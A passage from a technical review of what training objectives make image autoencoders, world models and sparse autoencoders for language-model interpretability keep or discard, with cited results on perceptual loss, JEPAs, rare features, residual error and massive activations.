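If a code loses a ball or a skin tone, an engineer can enlarge the code, collect different data or change the training objective. A new objective can recover the lost property without enlarging the code, but it will also treat something else as noise, possibly something that pixel MSE would have kept.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

MSE compares two images pixel by pixel, without regard to patterns. *Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss* (Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki, 2020) illustrates the problem with two small drawings. The first has black and white stripes one pixel wide. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel makes every pixel wrong and gives an MSE of 1, while a plain grey square in their place gives only 0.25. The second is a black and white picture with a small grey detail, and leaving out the detail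 barely changes the MSE.

A perceptual loss passes the original and the reconstruction through a second network p, whose own training is complete, and compares the activations:

loss = Σₖ (p(x)ₖ − p(x̂)ₖ)²

Pihlgren and colleagues based their perceptual loss on the early layers of AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, because later layers lose information about where things are. They trained autoencoders on 64-by-64-pixel images from a moon-landing game, then trained small neural networks to predict the lander's position from the code. With the pixel loss, the average error was about 13 pixels, a fifth of the image's width. With the perceptual loss, the best codes gave errors of 1.2 to 1.4 pixels. Linear probes on the perceptual codes had errors of at least 5.2 pixels, so much of the position information was encoded nonlinearly.

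The improvement was smaller on other images. The best accuracy at recognising animals and vehicles rose from 46% to 65%. On house-number digits, small neural networks did about equally well with both kinds of code, but the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 48% to 71%.

Some of this improvement comes from labels, because AlexNet was trained on labelled photographs. The perceptual codes had also lost some pixel detail. When Pihlgren and colleagues retrained all the decoders to minimise pixel error, the perceptual codes gave less accurate reconstructions on two of the three datasets. The perceptual loss treats whatever the second network barely responds to as noise. A network trained on everyday photographs may therefore be a poor choice for medical scans, where a faint lesion matters more than a sharp edge.

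### Giving some pixels more weight

The toy models of superposition had a hand-written importance for each feature. An image loss can have a weight for each pixel in the same way:

loss = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

If the weights are the same for every image, weighting each pixel's squared error by wᵢ is equivalent to multiplying the pixel by √wᵢ before training with ordinary MSE. A weight of 10 on the pixels of the ball that appears in 1% of images would raise its variance from 0.10 to about 1.0.

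Someone has to choose the weights, and a controller that already performs the task can help. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, wanted to check the safety of controllers that act on camera images. They trained a decoder to draw the camera image from the physical state, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. To set the weights, they covered one patch of a real image at a time and measured how much the controller's action changed. Each pixel's score ψᵢ is the average change for the patches that covered it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each image:

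wᵢ = w_low + (w_high − w_low) ψᵢ

They also added a term that compares the controller's actions on the two images, where C is the controller:

total loss = weighted reconstruction loss + λ ‖C(x̂) − C(x)‖²

The second term mattered most on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car builds up speed to climb a hill. Without it, the average action error was 0.248, even with the weighted loss and an image MSE of only 0.0023. Adding the term cut the action error to 0.018, while the image MSE rose slightly to 0.0029. In a braking task, adding it hardly changed the action error (0.0259 to 0.0254). The models with and without the term both used the pixel weights, so this comparison doesn't show how much the weights helped.

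Raising λ above 1 improved the actions only slightly more. At λ = 100, the image MSE was 2.8 to 10.8 times as high as without the action term, and Geng and colleagues note that the decoder then fits the controller rather than the camera. That may be acceptable when checking one fixed controller. But if the controller does not respond to a pedestrian, the pedestrian's pixels get a low weight, and a better controller trained later would need a new decoder.

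### Reconstructing only part of the image

Inverse dynamics trains a network to predict the action an agent took between two consecutive frames, so the network needs information about whatever the action changed. The training signal comes from the agent's record of its own actions, so this method can be used while the agent is still learning and has no finished controller.

Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, used this signal to choose which parts of the image DreamerV3 reconstructs. Their agent divides each frame into an 8-by-8 grid and predicts, from its previous internal state, how much attention to give each cell. It multiplies the frame by this mask before encoding it, and the decoder reconstructs only the masked frame. The loss is

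loss = L_dyn + L_rec + 0.1 L_sparse + L_inv

L_dyn is DreamerV3's usual loss for predicting its internal states, and L_rec is the error on the masked frame. L_sparse is the average attention, so it penalises attention spread across the whole frame. L_inv is the squared error in predicting the action. Without L_inv, the mask could shrink to almost nothing, since a blank frame is easy to reconstruct.

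With a random video frame behind the agent at every step, TaskSense averaged 490 over six tasks and DreamerV3 averaged 397. On plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 777. Islam and Huber describe the plain-background result as matching DreamerV3, but TaskSense scored much lower on Walker Run, 474 against 724. In Cheetah Run, TaskSense's mask concentrated on the cheetah's legs and suppressed its torso. Islam and Huber acknowledge assuming that the features that reveal the agent's actions are also the ones the task needs.

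Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, kept the whole image as the target but sent its parts through two separate codes. An attention map M decides how much each location in the decoder's features F takes from each code:

F = F_dynamics × M + F_background × (1 − M)

The agent uses only the dynamics code to predict, plan and practise inside the model. The background code lets the decoder complete the image. Inverse dynamics and a contrastive loss train the attention map, and the reconstruction loss does not affect it. When the researchers let the reconstruction loss adjust the map as well, attention spread almost evenly over the image, and the score on Cheetah Run with random video frames fell from 466 to 182.

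One experiment compared the codes learned by DreamerV3 and StarWM, using a coloured shape on random video frames. The agent's actions changed the shape's form, size and colour, while its position was random. Probes identified the form from DreamerV3's code 69% of the time, but only 29% of the time after the model had predicted 15 steps ahead, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With StarWM's code, they identified it 99.9% of the time, and 99.6% after 15 predicted steps. StarWM discarded most of the information about the shape's position when it was random, but kept it when the shape moved predictably.

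The scores on control tasks depended on the background. In the table, "continuous" means a video plays normally behind the agent, and "random" means its frames appear in random order. StarWM-R also trains the attention map to predict rewards. Each score is the average of three training runs.

| Task | Background | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | StarWM | StarWM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | Continuous | 327 | 936 | 905 | 857 |
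| | Random | 517 | 158 | 851 | 873 |
| Cartpole Swingup | Continuous | 160 | 652 | 309 | 771 |
| | Random | 144 | 140 | 563 | 651 |
| Cup Catch | Continuous | 118 | 359 | 114 | 304 |
| | Random | 23 | 239 | 98 | 303 |

R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder, did well with continuous video but poorly with random frames. StarWM handled both on Walker Walk, where the agent controls the whole body it needs to see. It lost the ball in Cup Catch because the ball moves only passively, so the agent's action at any one step explains little of the ball's movement. Zhang and colleagues report that adding rewards fixes this, but a score of about 300 is still far below the 948 StarWM reached on a plain background.

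Very small objects remain difficult for both methods. An 8-by-8 grid divides a 64-by-64-pixel frame into cells with four times the area of the 4-by-4-pixel ball. Zhang and colleagues concede that their grid can be too coarse for tiny objects.

### Learning from rewards or by telling images apart

The first Dreamer paper compared three ways to train a world model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, trained agents by predicting rewards alone, by predicting rewards and reconstructing images, and by predicting rewards with a contrastive loss on the images. For an internal state s and its matching image o, the contrastive part maximises

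ln q(s | o) − ln Σ q(s | o′)

where the sum runs over the images o′ in the training batch. The first term makes the state predictable from its own image, and the second makes it hard to predict from the others.

Reconstruction gave the best results on most tasks, agents trained with the contrastive loss solved about half, and reward prediction alone was not enough. That ranking is now mainly of historical interest because the tasks had plain backgrounds, which suit reconstruction, and newer agents without decoders have matched DreamerV3 on the standard tasks.

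Predicting only rewards worked poorly because, when data is limited and rewards are infrequent, most frames give the model little information about what to encode. This is still a problem, though Hafner and colleagues expected reward prediction to be sufficient with a large and varied dataset. For example, a robot rewarded only for catching a ball gets no direct signal about the ball until it succeeds. A representation learned only from rewards also omits anything irrelevant to them, so it may be useless for the robot's next task.

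A contrastive loss gets some information from every image, but it can miss details that aren't needed to tell images apart, such as the floor pattern that the Dreaming agent lost. Telling 256 images apart takes only 8 bits, which an easy feature such as background colour might supply. StarWM's contrastive loss compares consecutive frames with frames from other episodes, so it rewards encoding anything that stays the same within an episode. With random backgrounds, this helped the agent keep information about the fixed target in Reacher, and it scored 690. With continuous video, the background was also consistent within an episode, and the score fell to 391.

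### Predicting codes and the preference for slow features

A JEPA trains an encoder f and a predictor g to predict the code of the next observation from the current one:

loss = ‖g(f(xₜ)) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR

R requires the codes to vary, so that the model doesn't give every image the same code. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent versions do this. LeJEPA (2025) pushes the distribution of codes towards a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. LeWorldModel (2026) uses the same method in a world model that also receives the agent's actions. The V-JEPA models for video instead use a separate target encoder that the prediction loss doesn't adjust directly.

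Requiring the codes to vary doesn't determine what they vary with. Suppose the lighting is constant within each video but differs between videos. A code that records only the lighting is perfectly predictable from one frame to the next and varies across the dataset as required. It can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without any information about a moving ball.

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested this with videos of a single moving dot. They added background noise that either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within each video, then used linear probes to predict the dot's position from each model's representations. All the methods encoded the position when the noise changed, although reconstruction needed its settings tuned. With fixed noise, both JEPA versions failed to encode it, including one with a contrastive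 loss. Reconstruction still encoded it even when the noise was 1.5 times as bright as the dot. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a JEPA trained on dashcam videos might encode the clouds instead of the traffic.

Earlier work had proved only that a code containing nothing but noise can reach zero loss, not that training would produce one. *H-JEPA* (2026) argues that the objective favours such a code, and adds inverse dynamics to counter this. Its analysis can't distinguish a predictably moving distraction, such as a clock or a fan, from a still background.

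More recent models have the same weakness. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) describes a test in which LeWorldModel learned from videos of a robot arm and a cube. Linear probes could find the positions of both in the model's representation, but could find neither when the videos had fixed noise over them.

Karmann and colleagues ruled out lack of space in the code as the cause. They trained models on a version of Pong with a fast ball, two bats that the agent controls and a slowly changing score. Six numbers fully describe the positions and score, and each code had 192 numbers. The table shows the error of nonlinear probes, where 0 is perfect and 1 is about as good as guessing the average.

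| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned settings | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With the default settings, training removed information about the ball and the bats that a random encoder would have kept. Tuning recovered much of it in Pong, but in a golf game the tuned model still lost information about the ball and two of the three other features. The model trained with inverse dynamics kept information only about the bats, the only objects the agent's actions directly control.

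Karmann and colleagues' MotionJEPA kept all three. A second encoder turns the difference between consecutive frames into a code dₜ, and another network has to predict dₜ from the main codes of those two frames, so the main codes need information about what moved. This requires no record of actions, but the difference includes everything that moves, so a video playing behind the agent may well take up part of the code too.

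*Predictive Closure* offers a more general account of what a JEPA keeps. It proves that, among the sets of features S that fit in the code, ideal training selects the one whose current values give the most information about its own next values:

maximise I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

Here Yₜ(S) stands for the values of those features at time t, and I is the amount of information, in bits, that the two sets of values share. A feature that stays constant throughout a video predicts itself perfectly, which explains the preference for slow features. Whether a feature counts as slow depends on the time between frames, so changing that interval can change what the code keeps.

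The result also implies that a JEPA can keep an unpredictable feature if it helps predict others. When a traffic light changes at random, its current colour doesn't help predict its next one, but it may help predict whether a cyclist will stop. In controlled experiments, an unpredictable feature became easier to read from the code as it became more useful for predicting others. A JEPA may lose an unpredictable feature that predicts nothing else, even when the task depends on it. *Predictive Closure* cites an experiment by Pendharkar in which a random visual cue determined which action earned a reward, but probes could barely find the cue in the code.

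An engineer who knows which feature matters can add a loss for it. In the same experiments, requiring the code to reconstruct one image also strengthened another feature whose future values the image helped predict. However, it weakened other features that competed for space in the code. Because an added loss can weaken features that survived before, it is worth repeating the probes for every feature the task needs.

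### The case for reconstruction

Reconstruction needs no controller, actions, rewards or pretrained network, which is an advantage when nobody knows what people will later want to find in the images. Its loss also includes every pixel in every frame, so objects that never move contribute to it, as do objects that move too fast for a JEPA to retain.

Encoders trained to recognise what is in an image can lose fine detail that pixel training keeps. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VFM-VAE*, tried to rebuild images from one such encoder, SigLIP2, without changing it. They scored the results by rFID, which measures how much a set of reconstructions differs statistically from the originals in a recognition network's features, so lower scores are better.

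| Design | rFID |
|---|---|
| Standard decoder | 19.69 |
| Code supplied to the decoder at several scales | 14.35 |
| More powerful decoder | 1.08 |
| Earlier encoder layers and higher-resolution input added | 0.71 |

Most of the improvement came from the decoder, so the poor first result doesn't mean that the encoder had lost all the detail missing from the pictures. The last step suggests that some detail was missing from the encoder's final layer, although the higher resolution may also have helped.

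After longer training, VFM-VAE reached an rFID of 0.52. That was better than the 0.62 of SD-VAE, an ordinary image compressor, but worse than the 0.30 of VA-VAE, which trains its own encoder. But linear probes for the subject of the image were most accurate on VFM-VAE, at 43.2%, compared with 31.9% on VA-VAE and 8.0% on SD-VAE.

Bi and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the encoder unchanged loses some fine detail. rFID can understate this loss because it compares sets of images, so a sharp but incorrect digit may hardly affect it. In shorter training runs, a version with SigLIP2 had an rFID of 1.61 but a PSNR of only 18.7 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 12% of the full brightness range. Part of that error may come from training the decoder to produce realistic images.

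### Comparing the options

Many systems combine several of these objectives, as StarWM does, so the table describes what each contributes by itself.

| Objective | What it tends to keep | What it tends to drop | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel MSE | Anything that changes many pixels in many images | Small, faint or rare features | Only the images |
| Perceptual loss | Patterns that the second network responds to | Exact pixel values and patterns that network ignores | A pretrained network suited to the images |
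| Controller-weighted reconstruction | Pixels that change the controller's action | Anything the controller overlooks | A working controller |
| Reconstruction guided by inverse dynamics | Things the agent moves | Passive objects and details finer than the attention grid | A record of actions |
| Contrastive learning | Features that tell images apart | Details not needed to tell them apart | A rule for which images or states match |
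| Prediction of codes (JEPA) | Slow features, and those that help predict others | Fast features, and random ones that predict nothing else | Ordered frames and a suitable time step |
| Reward prediction alone | Features that predict the reward | Everything else, including what a later task may need | Frequent rewards for the right task |

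## Finding what a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more likely than an ordinary bottleneck to keep a rare feature, but it has a limited number of latents, and training tends to use them where they lower the loss most. As with objects in images, how much a latent can lower the loss depends on the size of the feature and how often it appears.

### How much a latent lowers the loss

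Suppose a language model's activations contain a feature that has size a whenever it is present, and one latent points in exactly the feature's direction. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, a latent activation of c gives a loss of

(a − c)² + λc

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Their sum is lowest at c = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. Without the latent, the loss would be a², so the latent saves

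a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)²

For a feature smaller than λ/2, the best c would be negative, which an SAE doesn't allow. The latent then stays at zero, so the SAE never codes the feature, however common it is. For a larger feature that appears in a share p of the tokens, the average saving is

gain = p(a − λ/2)²

With λ = 1, a feature of size 1 that appears in a tenth of the tokens has a gain of 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.025. A feature of size 5 that appears in one token in 100,000 has a gain of 0.00001 × 4.5², or about 0.0002. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, including the common feature gives the lower loss. The rare feature would need a size of about 50 to have the same gain.

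Other kinds of SAE treat size differently, but frequency has the same effect. A JumpReLU SAE has a fixed penalty of λ for each active latent, so the gain is p(a² − λ), and coding a feature smaller than √λ raises the loss. A TopK SAE has no penalty, so the gain is pa², provided the feature is among the k largest whenever it appears.

These formulas assume that all features have perpendicular directions, so the error on one doesn't affect the error on another. Features in superposition aren't all perpendicular. If a rare feature's direction overlaps with those of common features, the latents for the common ones may already reconstruct part of it, so adding a latent for the rare feature would reduce the error by less.

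Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, made the same assumption to work out how an ideal SAE would divide N latents among many features. If the features all have the same size, the ideal SAE has one latent for each of the N most frequent features, so a larger dictionary adds the next most frequent ones.

The answer can change if some features have more than one dimension, such as a position on a circle. A few latents can approximate the circle, and extra latents for shorter arcs reduce the error a little more. If the circular feature is common enough, each extra latent can reduce the total error more than the first latent for a rare feature would. In one simulation, a single feature of this kind took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

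Michaud and colleagues couldn't determine whether this happens in real networks. When they trained SAEs on artificial features that varied in strength as well as position, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features vary in the same way, the problem may be minor.

### Dictionary size and the rarity of concepts

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage grows with dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the network. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. Many latents were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

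| Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

To find out whether a concept had its own latent, the researchers gave the model a phrase that named it and recorded the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The model could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the largest sparse autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of them.

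The researchers also tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. A concept was equally likely to have or lack its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. For the largest SAE, that is roughly one token in 12 million. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

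The largest SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one but reached concepts only about four times rarer, because a larger share of its latents were dead. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

A concept without its own latent may still be in the SAE's code. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from the SAE. The SAE was trained on text very similar to the model's own training text, so the model itself may have represented the rarest concepts only weakly.

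Even with more latents, an SAE will miss rare features if training is too short to learn them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) showed that, under plain gradient descent, the updates to a latent's direction are proportional to how often its feature appears. A feature that is a thousand times rarer than another therefore takes about a thousand times as long to learn. Adam, which many SAEs are trained with, reduces this ratio, but in the paper's analysis only to about its square root, or 32 times in this example.

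The paper's own method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to cancel the effect of frequency. It also replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, and with the same number of latents, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features more accurately than the other methods tested.

The improvement on a real network was smaller. Vafaii and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and tested how well a single latent could perform each of 113 classification tasks. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 latents to 524,288, BeFOND's average accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, while two kinds of BatchTopK SAE improved by about 0.6 percentage points. These tasks don't specifically test rare concepts, so the direct evidence about rarity comes from the artificial data.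 BeFOND also needs more computation per token.

Researchers interested in a particular subject can make its concepts more common in the SAE's training data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained a general SAE further on text about one subject. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text. The specialised SAE's latents covered a much larger share of rare words in physics papers than the latents of an SAE trained further on general text.

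They also tried a "tilted" loss, which gives more weight to the inputs with the largest errors:

tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

If 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.04, but the tilted loss with t = 5 is 4.08. Reducing the error on that one input then lowers the tilted loss far more than small improvements to the others. Muhamed and colleagues found that training with the tilted loss helped the SAE detect more rare concepts, though each latent could control a concept somewhat less precisely. The tilted loss also gives more weight to inputs that are hard to rebuild for reasons other than rarity.

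### The structure of the remainder

Some of what an SAE misses doesn't look like rare features that a larger dictionary would add. Gao and colleagues found that the error falls as dictionaries grow but seems to approach a level above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the remainder, x − x̂, in SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

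They first fitted a linear map that predicts the remainder from the original activation x. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, the feature's contribution to x stays in the remainder, and a linear map can predict it from x. The predictable part of the remainder is therefore a natural place to look for missing features. This part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the remainder, with lower shares for larger dictionaries and higher L0.

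The part of the error that the map can't predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, hardly changed with dictionary size. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, it stayed at about the same share of the activations' variance as dictionaries grew, while the total error fell. At some other layers, it decreased slightly.

To see whether the two parts differ, the researchers trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict when each latent would be active from a description of it. These differences are modest, but both suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer features that an SAE could learn.

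Nonlinear error still affects the network's predictions. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction made them worse, and adding back either part of the remainder partly reversed this, roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

A better encoder didn't help much. Searching for the best latents for each input while keeping the same dictionary cut the unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, and almost all of that reduction came from the linear part of the error. The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, so some of that error may come from earlier computations in a form that one layer's dictionary can't represent.

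Large SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as small ones, so it is useful to examine the tokens a small SAE reconstructs worst before training a large one.

### Stable cues and varied behaviour

An SAE can also miss something common if its representation varies too much between examples. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple model of this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They assumed that the activations on reasoning text have two parts. One is a stable cue of size a, such as a direction for the word "wait". The other represents the many ways of phrasing and organising the same argument. It has a typical total size of b and is spread at random over m other perpendicular directions.

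Each of those m directions has a typical size of only b/√m. As in the calculation for a single feature, an L1 penalty removes anything below λ/2. With λ, a and b all equal to 1, the cue keeps an activation of 0.5 however large m is. If m is 16, a typical value in the other directions is 0.25, half of what it would need to appear in the code. The theorem gives an upper limit on the share of the varied part's squared size that the code keeps:

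√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

This is about 5% when m is 16 and less than a millionth when m is 100. Ma and colleagues proved a similar result for TopK. Both results assume a dictionary that already contains the right directions and don't cover how training finds one. A real SAE might learn latents for common combinations of those directions, so the theory gives only a reason to suspect that cues will dominate.

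The researchers then looked for reasoning features in six language models. Following earlier work, they chose as candidates the 100 latents in each SAE whose activations differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. For each candidate, they took a few of the words or phrases that activated it most and inserted them into the web text. These insertions significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Some of the increases were small, but 23% to 66% of the candidates on three of the models had a large increase.

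For 248 of the candidates that the inserted words didn't activate, the researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the latent, and paraphrased reasoning text so that the activation almost disappeared. None of the 248 met the criteria for a reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". In a small test on one model, amplifying each of the top three candidates either lowered accuracy on competition mathematics or left it unchanged.

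A latent that tracked reasoning most of the time could still fail the strict criteria, because the search had up to ten rounds to find a few exceptions. Each text was also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for a multi-step argument. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread across many latents, which a test of single latents would miss. Their results are a good reason not to label a latent "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text, but the network may still represent reasoning in some other form.

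### When one direction dominates the activations

Explained variance can hide how much an SAE has missed. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along the first principal component. This is due to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first token. They draw the network's attention mechanism to those tokens and can be almost the same whatever the text is about.

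An SAE rebuilds this dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all the error lies outside it. If w is the share of the variance along the dominant direction, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ (total unexplained share) / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction, about 890 times the fraction they missed overall.

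The dominant direction also distorted the ranking of latents by importance. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the network's predictions got worse. They then trained the same SAE from other random starts and counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

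The reason is that there are many equally good ways to rebuild a single direction. Suppose the dominant component has size a. One latent can rebuild it by pointing along it with activation a. Two latents can also rebuild it by pointing at an angle θ on either side of it, each with activation a/(2 cos θ), because their perpendicular parts cancel. The two can tilt along any perpendicular direction, so each run can end up with a different pair, or a different larger group. Delisle and Tan call these latents "tiles".

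Tiles look important because removing one leaves nothing to cancel the sideways part of the other latent in its pair. At an angle of 80°, removing both latents adds a² to the squared error, but removing only one adds about 8.3a². Consistent with this explanation, removing only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent in four models. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its alive latents, but in the most affected models they filled the top of the ranking.

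TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large their activations are, so a pair of tiles has the same loss as a single aligned latent if k leaves room for the extra latent. An L1 penalty favours the single latent, because the pair at 80° needs a total activation of 5.8a. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the match rate among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. BatchTopK and their version of JumpReLU had the same problem as TopK, and doubling the dictionary size left the number of tiles almost unchanged.

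Their main correction, called bypass, keeps the dominant direction out of the SAE:

1. Subtract the average activation and find the first principal component.
2. Remove each activation's component along that direction, and train the SAE on what is left.
3. Add the component and the average back to the SAE's output before passing it to the network, which needs them to work normally.

A simpler correction that works for an existing SAE is to exclude from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the alive latents. The table shows the percentage of latents with a match in another run.

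| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50, simpler correction | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
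| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Bypass also improved the reconstructions, probably because it freed latents for other uses. Error outside the dominant direction fell by between 0.8% and 33.9%, depending on the model. The largest fall was in Qwen-2.5-7B, where about 22% of the variance outside that direction would still be unexplained. Replacing activations with the new reconstructions damaged the network's predictions up to 44% less. In three of the models, whenever a token had massive activations, an ordinary SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the dominant one.

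The comparison slightly favours bypass, because it stores the dominant component as an extra number. With 63 latents plus that number, bypass kept 99.4% of the improvement in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68% to 80% in the three other models tested.

Delisle and Tan also tested whether the new rankings were better for changing a network's behavior. They chose five latents from each top 50 and tried to use them to switch the network's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The simpler correction raised it to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively.

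Neither correction makes the whole dictionary reproducible. With bypass, 44% to 68% of all latents had a match in another run, about the same as before. The accuracy of probes using 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point on average. The two Gemma models needed little correction because their top latents already matched well.

### Checking a dictionary for omissions

The first step is to measure the remainder on new text. Explained variance should be reported separately for the dominant direction and for everything else, because the total can be close to 100% even when the score for everything else is poor. Fitting a linear map from the activations to the remainder then gives a rough idea of whether a larger dictionary would help. If the map predicts much of the remainder, there may be features left to learn, but if it predicts little, more latents may not help much.

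A dominant direction is worth removing before training and adding back afterwards. Subtracting the average activation is sometimes enough. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a robot's control network in which an offset common to all activations made up 88% to 95% of their length. With the offset in place, no setting of the sparsity penalty gave a dictionary with close to the intended 50 active latents. But Delisle and Tan still found a dominant direction after subtracting the average from all their activations, so the variance needs checking again after this step.

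The choice of tokens also affects the scores, so comparing published scores requires checking which tokens they include. Leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan also tested Qwen Scope, a published set of SAEs trained without extreme activations. On all tokens, the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction was typically 99 times the unexplained share of the total variance. After they removed the most extreme 0.8% of activations, the two shares were almost equal.

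Neither score shows whether a particular rare concept has survived, since it contributes so little to the variance. To test for one, such as a London borough, researchers can collect texts that mention it and similar texts that don't, then train separate probes on the original activations, the reconstructions and single latents. Ordinary text would contain too few examples. The results can be read as follows:

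| Original activations | Reconstruction | Best single latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The network may not represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can find |
| Yes | No | No | The SAE has discarded it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The SAE has kept it, but spread over several latents |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | One latent separates these texts, though it may respond to a related cue |

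The probe on the original activations needs to come first. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* didn't use one part of a second robot's network for its dictionary because a linear probe could find only 7 of 21 named concepts there.

It also helps to look at the examples that activate a latent. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled attributes in photographs of birds. None of the four photographs retrieved for the latent matched to "purple underparts" showed a bird with that attribute. The SAE probably had too little data to learn a latent for it, since very few photographs in the collection show purple underparts.

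## Recognising features distorted by the sparsity penalty

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still divide them into the wrong features. Many dictionaries can give the same reconstruction, and training favours the one with the sparsest code, even if its latents don't match the directions the network uses.

### How an elephant latent absorbs "animal"

Suppose a language model represents "animal" and "elephant" as perpendicular unit vectors, a and e. An elephant is always an animal, so the activation on the word "elephant" is a + e. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. On "elephant", both latents are active with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

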